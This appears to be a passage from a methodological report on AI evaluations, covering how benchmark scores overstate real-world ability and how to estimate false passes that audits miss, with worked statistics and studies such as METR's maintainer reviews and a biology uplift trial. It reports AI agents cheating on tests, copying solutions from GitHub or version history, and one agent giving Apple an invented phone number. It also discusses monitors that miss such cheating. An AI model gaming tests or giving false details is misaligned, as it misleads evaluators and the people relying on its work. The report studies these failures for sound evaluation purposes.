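The first step is to link each task to a stage of the harm or job of concern. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the decision that the score will inform, then describes the threat, picks out the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and sets a threshold. In its example, an official worries that software developers employed at power plants or similar sites could use AI to attack them. These developers can already program and already know the network, so testing either skill would be irrelevant. They lack the skill to move from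 one machine to the next inside the network, and the suggested threshold is doing so undetected by standard security products. A model could solve a version of this task on an unmonitored network without cheating and still be far from the threshold.

Practitioners then rate how realistic each task is and list what it leaves out. It helps to ask them which information in the task a real worker would have to find out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test on raw experimental data for a similar reason. Earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations.

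Several people should rate each task independently, and the evaluator should measure how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed rate of agreement and *C* is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each call 80% of tasks realistic, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only about 0.38. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between people judging whether one code change repaired an earlier one, a much more concrete question than whether a task is realistic.

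Experts should also judge the finished work, preferably without knowing who produced it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, revisions that had passed automated checks. For documentation updates, 85.4% were likely to accept a human's revision and 66.9% an AI's. For routine cleanup, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. Some of this suspicion of AI work may be reasonable, but it means that raters who know the source are not judging the work alone.

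The last step is to compare the experts' verdicts with what happens in the field. Software is the area where researchers have carried out most of these steps.

### Code that passes its tests and code that people can use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) took 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed (95% interval ±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, one per task, and found none that the project could accept without changes.

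| Problem found in review | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job. The reviewers weren't the projects' own developers, and METR calls these times very rough. The headline result, zero of 15 submissions accepted, should also be read cautiously because only four had passed the tests. With zero of four accepted, the true acceptance rate among passing submissions could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

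A larger study followed, which avoids the problem of small numbers. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks without being told where each patch came from. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

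The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get 50%. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

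Dividing by 0.68 corrects for maintainers rejecting good patches, but not for them accepting bad ones. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the 34% in METR's example would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the original patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

The maintainers chose among three reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

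These reasons have different consequences for a lower bound. A patch that doesn't fix the issue is a false pass that the tests were too lax to catch, and it belongs in the first bracket. A patch that works but is badly written is a real pass, and it widens the realism gap only if the claim is about code that a project would accept. For example, missing documentation matters to a company that wants to automate its engineering, but not to an attacker who needs a script to work once.

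METR also does not claim that the difference is a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. Part of the apparent realism gap may therefore be due to under-elicitation, in which case *w* is higher than the acceptance rate suggests.

Some benchmarks now build the maintainers' standards into the grading. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that a submission scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a blocker. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. This approach takes less work than having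 experts review every patch, but it catches only the objections the experts anticipated.

### What happens to work that experts accept

Maintainers can also accept work that doesn't do what it promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases where the change came with tests, those tests also passed on the old code, so a reviewer couldn't have used them to tell whether the change worked.

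Barnett followed accepted changes over a longer period, 6,774 by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. He found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change, so the ratio doesn't isolate ability, but it does
 show that some changes needed repair after a maintainer had approved them. The agent that wrote the original change also made 69.6% of the repairs, which it could not have done in a one-attempt test.

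Field results also have weaknesses. METR's best-known field experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025, although models at the time did well on coding benchmarks. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the new data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit of AI tools.

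Results for whole companies measure a model's ability even less directly. A Harvard study of more than 700 firms, reported in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, found that firms produced 30% more code after introducing agents, but the number of planned tasks they finished did not change significantly. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%. A slow review process can hold back a firm's output even when every submission is excellent.

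### Virology questions and a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, the non-profit Active Site tested whether such models could help novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, the largest of its kind.

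The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

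The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 22% on average |
| Novices with AI on the same test | 28% |
| Recent models alone on the same test | 55–61% |
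| Novices with AI, core laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed |
| Novices with internet only, core laboratory tasks | 6.6% completed |

The test scores come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which describes the test as 322 troubleshooting questions, the same number as in OpenAI's proxy. The models that scored 55–61% are newer than most in the trial, but o3's result shows that strong scores and weak laboratory help coincided.

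The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That is at most a modest benefit, and much less than a reader might have expected from a model that outscored nearly all the experts.

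One explanation is that the test measures the model without a user. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Novices fail to use much of the model's ability, even on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of biology problems, but that models working alone often did better than novices using them.

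Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many participants had gone wrong before manual skill mattered. The DNA task began with a purely computational step, choosing which fragments to join. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was perhaps 41% rather than 21%.

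The models had often given wrong advice at that step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial doesn't show how much today's models would help. The researchers' organisation, SecureBio, also developed the virology test, so it has some stake in the question, but the notebooks are good evidence. The trial does show that a high score on the virology questions, even though every answer was honest, did not guarantee sound advice on a neighbouring step of the same work.

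### Tasks precise enough to train on

A realism gap can also grow over time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. A benchmark needs a fixed environment, a clear goal and an automatic grader, and so does reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Harbor, the platform that hosts Terminal-Bench, is also a training platform.

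A developer can therefore train on tasks that closely resemble the test without using any test items. The model does learn to do such tasks, so an auditor would find no leak and no false pass. But *θ* can rise much faster than *w*, because work that nobody can grade automatically gets less of this training. In medicine, for example, a model that always guesses scores better on multiple-choice questions but is a worse adviser to a doctor.

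This is a good reason to expect a growing gap, but not a measurement of one. How much the gap grows depends on how far training on gradable tasks carries over to other tasks. METR's study of maintainers offers a little evidence of a growing gap, since scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In its 2025 study, METR also saw agents make decent progress on documentation and tests, and thought these skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

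### What tests withhold

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that a test can understate a model's ability. It can block an agent with a rate limit or a check for human users, give it a small budget and forbid anyone to help. In real work, a person can clear such an obstacle in a minute. The realism gap can then be negative, meaning the model does better at real work than on the test.

They propose open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long task in a real setting, people may help with incidental obstacles, and experts study the logs in detail. In their first, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track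 of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

A benchmark could easily have recorded this run as a failure at the first login prompt. But the log shows that the agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the sound switch in the published app does nothing. Apple's approval, like a maintainer's, was a fairly coarse test of quality.

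An open-world success is strong evidence that an agent can do a task at least once, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such runs are hard to reproduce, that human help makes it unclear how much credit the agent deserves, and that an agent on the open internet may have found a ready-made solution. Evaluators who want realism therefore have to allow some of the sources of false passes that the earlier audits removed. Gekker and colleagues describe the same conflict in cybersecurity.

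Even a laboratory trial may understate how much a model can help. In a post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's authors points out that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. The author adds that outsiders could take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

### What expert judgement can settle

Experts are well placed to say what a task leaves out, but they are much less reliable at predicting how much the omission matters. Before seeing the trial's results, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the predicted advantage for AI didn't appear. The trial's designers had expected even higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%. Experts also misjudged individual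 steps. They expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it.

Agreement among experts doesn't remove this problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's answers. The results were new evidence, but people who read each other's forecasts can also converge on a shared mistake.

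An expert also usually can't tell from finished work how the model produced it. In its 2025 study, METR had to exclude some runs because the agents had found the original developers' solution on GitHub. Expert review of outputs therefore doesn't replace an audit of transcripts.

Trials answer the question more directly, but they are slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Its co-author suggests running about two trials a year to check whether the benchmarks still mean what evaluators think they mean, and using benchmarks for the models released in between.

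Between trials, an expert's objection to a task is more informative than an expert's approval. If practitioners agree that the task skips a step the harm requires, the score can't be a lower bound on the capability to cause that harm, however clean the passes are. If they find nothing missing, the realism gap may still be large, as it was for virology questions that experts themselves wrote.

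## Estimating the false passes that an audit misses

Few audits catch every false pass. The false passes that remain in the score are called residual false passes. An evaluator can estimate their number from the audit's sensitivity, which is the share of false passes it catches.

### From flagged passes to missed ones

Suppose an audit flags *D* passes, every flag is correct, and the sensitivity is *s*. If the score originally contained *N* false passes, the audit should have caught about *sN* of them. Setting *sN* equal to *D* gives

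*N* ≈ *D*/*s*

and the number still in the score after the audit is

*N* − *D* ≈ *D*(1 − *s*)/*s*

To measure *s*, the evaluator needs runs that are known to be false passes. One way to get them is to tell agents to cheat. The evaluator mixes these runs into the reviewers' queue without labels and counts how many the reviewers catch.

For example, suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers read all 60 passes and flag 12 as false. They also catch 40 of 50 planted false passes, so *s*, the share of false passes they catch, is about 80%. Dividing 12 by 0.8 gives an estimate of about 15 false passes, of which the reviewers missed about 3. The score is 60% before the audit, 48% with the flagged passes counted as failures, and about 45% after also subtracting the estimated 3 that were missed.

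Subtracting all 3 is cautious, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, and passes on such tasks don't count towards *f*, the undeserved passes. The 45% therefore serves as a lower bound on ability, not a best estimate.

Fifty planted cases give only a rough estimate of *s*. The 95% lower confidence limit for 40 out of 50 is about 68%, and at that sensitivity the reviewers would have missed 5 or 6 false passes. Chance also affects how many of the real false passes reviewers catch. Even if *s* were exactly 80%, reviewers facing 19 false passes would catch 12 or fewer about 7% of the time, so catching 12 doesn't rule out a total of 19 at 95% confidence. If *s* is 68%, it doesn't rule out a total of 23.

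| Assumption | False passes in total | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 60% |
| The audit caught everything | 12 | 0 | 48% |
| Sensitivity of 80% | 15 | 3 | 45% |
| Sensitivity of 68% | 17.5 | 5.5 | 42% |
| Sensitivity of 68% and an unlucky audit | 23 | 11 | 37% |

The last row combines two limits that can each fail 5% of the time, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

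### Sensitivity depends on the kind of false pass

An audit can catch most false passes of one kind and miss most of another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that traces where each value in an agent's answer came from. It looks for values that match the reference answer but appear neither in anything the agent read nor in the output of any code it ran. To test the check, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs it had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the value. It flagged only 2 of 45 runs in which code that the agent had executed wrote the value, because the value then looked like the result of a computation.

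With the first rate (95%), an audit that flagged 12 false passes would have missed fewer than one. With the second (4%), the formula gives 270 false passes, which is impossible in a test with 60 passes. Pooling the two gives a sensitivity of 46% and about 14 missed false passes, but those figures depend on how many runs of each kind the researchers planted. An evaluator should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each kind and apply it only to flags of that kind. Where the sensitivity is 4%, finding no flags is almost no evidence that there were no false passes.

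Sediqin and colleagues also checked by hand all 63 runs they had flagged for two of the models, and every flag was correct. Accurate flags therefore don't show that an audit catches most false passes.

Measured detection performance also depends on the form of the test cases. *RH-Detect* kept the detection task fixed and varied the source of the runs and how the transcripts were presented. These changes affected measured performance as much as switching detectors did. An evaluator should therefore estimate sensitivity by planting false passes in the benchmark under audit and showing them to reviewers in the same format as the real runs, rather than use an estimate from another study.

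### When some of the flags are wrong

If people check every flag, there should be few false alarms and the simple formula is adequate. The planted cases must then go through the human check too, since people can wrongly clear a false pass. An automated audit without a human check needs a correction for false alarms.

Let *q* be the share of passes that are false, *g* the share that the audit flags and *e* the share of valid passes that it flags by mistake. The flags consist of the false passes it catches and its false alarms:

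*g* = *sq* + *e*(1 − *q*)

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*g* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to evaluations graded by a language model.

In the example, the audit flagged 12 of 60 passes, so *g* is 20%. If *s* is 80% and *e* is 5%, *q* is also 20%, or 12 false passes. The audit caught about 9.6 of them and missed about 2.4, which happens to equal the number of false alarms. If *e* is 10%, the estimate falls to 8.6 false passes and the corrected score rises to 51%. If *e* is above 20%, the estimate is negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that an impossible result means the assumed error rates can't be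 right for the data. The validation cases may have been too different from the real ones.

Edwards and colleagues also show how uncertain the correction can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. An evaluator who plants 50 false passes but checks the audit on only a handful of honest runs will have the same problem.

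We can apply the correction to HackDetect's audit of GPT-5.5 on Frontier Science, which flagged 65% of the passes. If the error rates from its hand-labelled sample (76% sensitivity and a 17% false-alarm rate) hold for all the passes, about 81% of them were false. The score of 59% falls to 21% when the flagged passes count as failures and to 11% after the correction. But the false-alarm rate comes from only 12 honest runs and could be from 2% to 48%, which would put the corrected score between 9% and 24%.

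The correction also becomes unstable when *s* and *e* are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a one-point change in the share of flagged passes moves the estimate by ten points. The same paper notes that error rates measured on one model's output apply to another's only if the judge makes the same errors on both. This is doubtful for cheating, since AISI found that cheating methods vary widely between models.

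Experts can instead examine a random sample of the real passes in depth, which requires no planted cases. The paper describes an estimator, PPI++, that starts from the share of false passes in this sample and adjusts it according to whether the automated audit flags a larger share of passes in the full set than in the sample. This works for any mix of false passes, provided the experts' verdicts are correct.

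*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, handles the correction sensibly. Its main results are the violations that a program can verify and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's findings. It presents the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis to check how much the result depends on the judge's errors.

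### When the audit finds nothing

If an audit flags no passes, *D*/*s* is zero whatever the sensitivity, so the formula gives the same estimate whether the score is clean or the audit is useless. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

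The number of cases sets a limit even if detection is perfect. The chance that reviewers find nothing in *n* randomly chosen passes is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit, in the form used by *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 passes, the limit is 4.9%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by *n*, which gives 5%.

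If reviewers miss some false passes, the upper limit on the false-pass rate covers only those they would have caught, so the evaluator has to divide it by *s*, the reviewers' sensitivity. Suppose a model passes 600 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers find no false passes in a random sample of 60 passes. With perfect detection, up to 29 of the 600 passes could still be false, which is 2.9 points of the score. At a sensitivity of 80%, the limit rises to 6.1% of passes. At 50%, it rises to 9.7%, so up to 58 passes could be false, or 5.8 points.

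The limit is much tighter when reviewers read every pass, because the only uncertainty left is how many false passes they missed. Suppose a model has 60 passes and reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% read them all. If two were false, the reviewers would miss both only 4% of the time, so the evaluator can rule out more than one. At a sensitivity of 50%, the evaluator can rule out more than four. These limits assume that reviewers miss each false pass independently. If several rely on the same trick and the reviewers don't recognise it, they will miss all of them.

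An automated check can find no failures and still miss many defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check failed none of 100 conversations, so the formula above would put the upper limit at about 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The language model inside the check had flagged many such problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Its rubric had no category for errors in the cart or in confirming an order, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about these under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not on the rubric scores. An evaluator who tested only the language model would have concluded that the check worked fairly well. Planted cases therefore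 need to go through the whole process, up to the count that the evaluator publishes.

### Several runs of the same task

The limit of 4.9% assumes that the 60 passes are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 12 tasks with five runs each. A lax test or an exposed answer file is a flaw in the task, so passes on the same task tend to be all false or all genuine.

A standard formula converts such a sample into an equivalent number of independent passes. With *m* runs per task and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same task, *n* passes are worth

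*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The 60 passes count as 60 independent passes if *ρ* is zero, but as only 12 if *ρ* is 1, which raises the upper limit on false passes to 22%.

Sediqin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat 87 professional tasks five times each and found that 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If false passes were as strongly clustered by task, *ρ* would be 0.78, and the 60 passes would give only as much information as about 15 independent ones. The upper limit would be about 19%, nearly four times the simple figure. False passes may be more or less clustered than scores, so an evaluator should calculate *ρ* from the audit's own flags where there are enough of them.

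For rates above zero, *ScopeBench* handles the problem by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. It resamples whole tasks instead of individual runs. Bootstrapping doesn't help when the audit finds no false passes, because every resample will also have none.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

Evaluators can also estimate missed cases without planting any, by comparing what two reviewers find independently. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992. In an inspection, the defects that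 the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 false passes, another finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 15 of the first reviewer's 20, or 75%. If 25 is 75% of the total, there are about 33 false passes. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is now the number they both found. Together, the two reviewers found 30 different cases, so they missed about 3.

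Unlike planting, this method uses the false passes that really occurred. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports critics' argument that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Sensitivity measured on planted cheating may be too high for the same reason.

But capture–recapture has a similar weakness, because the formula assumes all false passes are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 50, of which 20 are obvious and 30 are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 24, with about 17 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 33. Together the reviewers have found about 31, so they conclude they missed 2 or 3 when they actually missed about 19. Both lists consist mostly of obvious cases, and the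 large overlap makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. If neither reviewer can detect a certain kind of false pass, the estimate leaves that kind out.

Tests on real documents show the same bias. Briand and colleagues applied several versions of the method to software requirements documents whose defects they already knew. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the versions was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. With three, the typical error of the best version was more than 27%. With four or five, versions that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions.

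Language models that share a rubric are likely to share blind spots, so adding more of them may increase the overlap without finding many new cases. Comparing methods that work differently, such as reading transcripts and checking for suspicious scores, is better. When METR compared these two on RE-Bench, the transcript monitor found four cases and the score check found three, including two that the monitor also found. The formula gives an estimated total of six, and METR had found five, so perhaps both methods missed one. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

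Methods that detect different problems can also make the estimate too high. Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to each run, and between a third and a half of the flagged tasks were caught by only one check. The formula would treat this small overlap as a sign of many missed cases, but the overlap is small because the checks detect different problems. This error is on the safe side for a lower bound because it pushes the bound down.

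*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before discussing them.

### Bounds that need only a maximum

Sometimes an evaluator can't estimate how many passes are false but is willing to assume a maximum. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, work out what such an assumption implies. If at most a share *λ* of the results are wrong, and the errors can fall on any of them, a true rate behind an observed rate *p* must lie between

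*p* − *λ* and *p* + *λ*

or between 0 and 1 where those limits go further. With a score of 60% and at most 10% of results wrong, the true score is between 50% and 70%. If the only errors are false passes, the upper end is 60%. No method can narrow these bounds without further information, and Horowitz and Manski argue that reporting them is more natural than choosing a single figure that the data can't determine.

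They also give narrower bounds for errors that are unrelated to the true results:

(*p* − *λ*)/(1 − *λ*) and *p*/(1 − *λ*)

These would put the score between 55.6% and 66.7%. An evaluator shouldn't use them when false passes may come from cheating, because agents are more likely to take shortcuts on tasks they can't do. The wider bounds allow for this.

The evaluator still has to justify *λ*, and published rates from other audits are a poor guide. For Cybench alone, they range from 0.3% of runs to 37.1% of passes. The bounds are also of little use for low scores. If a model scores 8% and up to 10% of results may be wrong, the lower bound is zero, so the score doesn't show that the model can do any of the tasks.

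### False passes that nobody has thought of

All these methods rely on false passes that somebody can recognise. Planted cases come from a list of known tricks, capture–recapture needs at least one reviewer to notice a case, and experts who examine a random sample can still be fooled. A sensitivity of 80% means that the audit catches 80% of false passes of the kinds the evaluator planted, when they occur in the same proportions. For a new kind, the sensitivity could be anything from 0% to 100%.

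To reduce this problem, evaluators can have somebody outside the audit team plant cases without telling the reviewers what kinds to expect. The team can also remove one known kind of cheating from the rubric and see whether the reviewers still catch it, which gives some idea of how well the audit detects kinds of cheating that the team didn't anticipate.

Impossible tasks are probably the best source of test cases, because a pass on one is false even if nobody understands how the model got it. If an evaluator adds these passes to the reviewers' queue, the share the reviewers flag measures their sensitivity to the model's own tricks. The measure still leaves out some kinds of false pass, such as a remembered solution to a real task, which would fail an altered test.

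In measurement science, the rule for this situation is to correct a result for every recognised significant systematic effect before stating its uncertainty. JCGM (2008), the international guide to expressing uncertainty in measurement, assumes that people have done this and have made every effort to identify such effects. A laboratory that knows its scale reads two grams too high must subtract the two grams, and can't just report the reading with a margin for random variation.

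By that standard, a raw pass rate with a confidence interval is incomplete if the evaluator knows that some passes are false. The corrected score and the limits described above meet the first part of the rule, and a serious search for shortcuts, leaks and grading errors meets the second. But an unrecognised effect contributes to the error without appearing in the stated uncertainty. The same is true of measurements made with a scale, but AI evaluations have the further problem that each new model may find a shortcut that earlier ones didn't.

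### Comparing the upper limit with the distance to a threshold

The same guide leaves open how to use an uncertainty to decide whether an action is safe. For a capability score, a reasonable rule is that the evidence supports the claim that a model can do at least a given share of the tasks if

audited score − upper limit on residual false passes ≥ threshold

with all three expressed as shares of tasks. The audited score counts flagged passes as failures. In the example from the beginning of this section, it is 48% and the cautious upper limit is 11 points, which leaves 37%. The evidence therefore supports a claim that the model can do at least 35% of the tasks, but not that it can do 40%. Using the central estimate of 3 missed passes would have supported both.

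If the claim covers similar tasks outside the test, the evaluator also has to subtract a margin for sampling error. A claim about real work has to account for the realism gap as well.

A reader who doubts the published sensitivity can work out how low it would have to be to overturn the claim. If the audited score exceeds the threshold by *M* tasks, the expected number of missed passes equals that margin when

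*s* = *D*/(*D* + *M*)

With 12 flagged passes and a margin of 8 tasks, this threshold is 12 / (12 + 8), or 60%. The reader then has to judge whether the audit could have caught less than 60% of all false passes, including unfamiliar kinds, which is easier than judging its exact sensitivity.

Some scores are so far above a threshold that the exact number of missed false passes hardly matters. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on OpenAI's virology questions by almost 25 points, so about 80 of its 180 correct answers would have to be false passes to bring its score down to the threshold. When a score is only a few points above a threshold, a few missed false passes can determine whether the model really exceeded it.

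If a claim fails the test, planting more cases may not help much. If the reviewers in the example had caught 160 of 200 planted false passes instead of 40 of 50, the upper limit would have fallen only from 11 to 9, and the claim of 40% would still have failed. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance in how many real false passes they caught. A second review by a different method, or a rerun with the loophole closed, would help more.

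Because of under-elicitation, a model that fails the test may still be above the threshold, and a developer may still have good reason to add safeguards. For a time horizon, the evaluator should refit the curve rather than do a simple subtraction, counting the possible remaining false passes as failures on the longest tasks, where they have the most effect.

To apply the rule, a reader needs the following figures from the evaluator.

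| Figure | In the example | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, runs per task and passes | 100, 1 and 60 | Calculate the raw score and allow for repeated runs |
| Passes reviewed and how the evaluator chose them | All 60 | Tell whether the limit must also cover unread passes |
| Flagged passes, by kind, and how they were scored | 12, as failures | Recalculate the score under another treatment |
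| Planted false passes caught, by kind | 40 of 50 | Estimate the sensitivity and its lower limit |
| Honest runs wrongly flagged | None, after human checks | Correct for false alarms |
| Cases found by each reviewer and by both | Not collected | Make a second estimate of the missed cases |
| Upper limit on residual false passes, with its confidence level | 11 points, at least 90% | Compare it with the distance to a threshold |

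Evaluators often have some of these figures already. AISI, for example, has estimated how often its monitor misses known cases, but didn't include the figure in its post. CAISI stores the labels from its human reviews to validate later audits, and those labels could fill several rows of the table.

CAISI also encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, or a representative subset if some tasks must stay private. The SWE-bench project publishes the logs of entries to its leaderboard. After somebody discovered that agents could read solutions in the version history, outsiders were able to check those logs to see how much this had affected the results. Published transcripts let people check for kinds of false pass that nobody knew about at the time of the audit.
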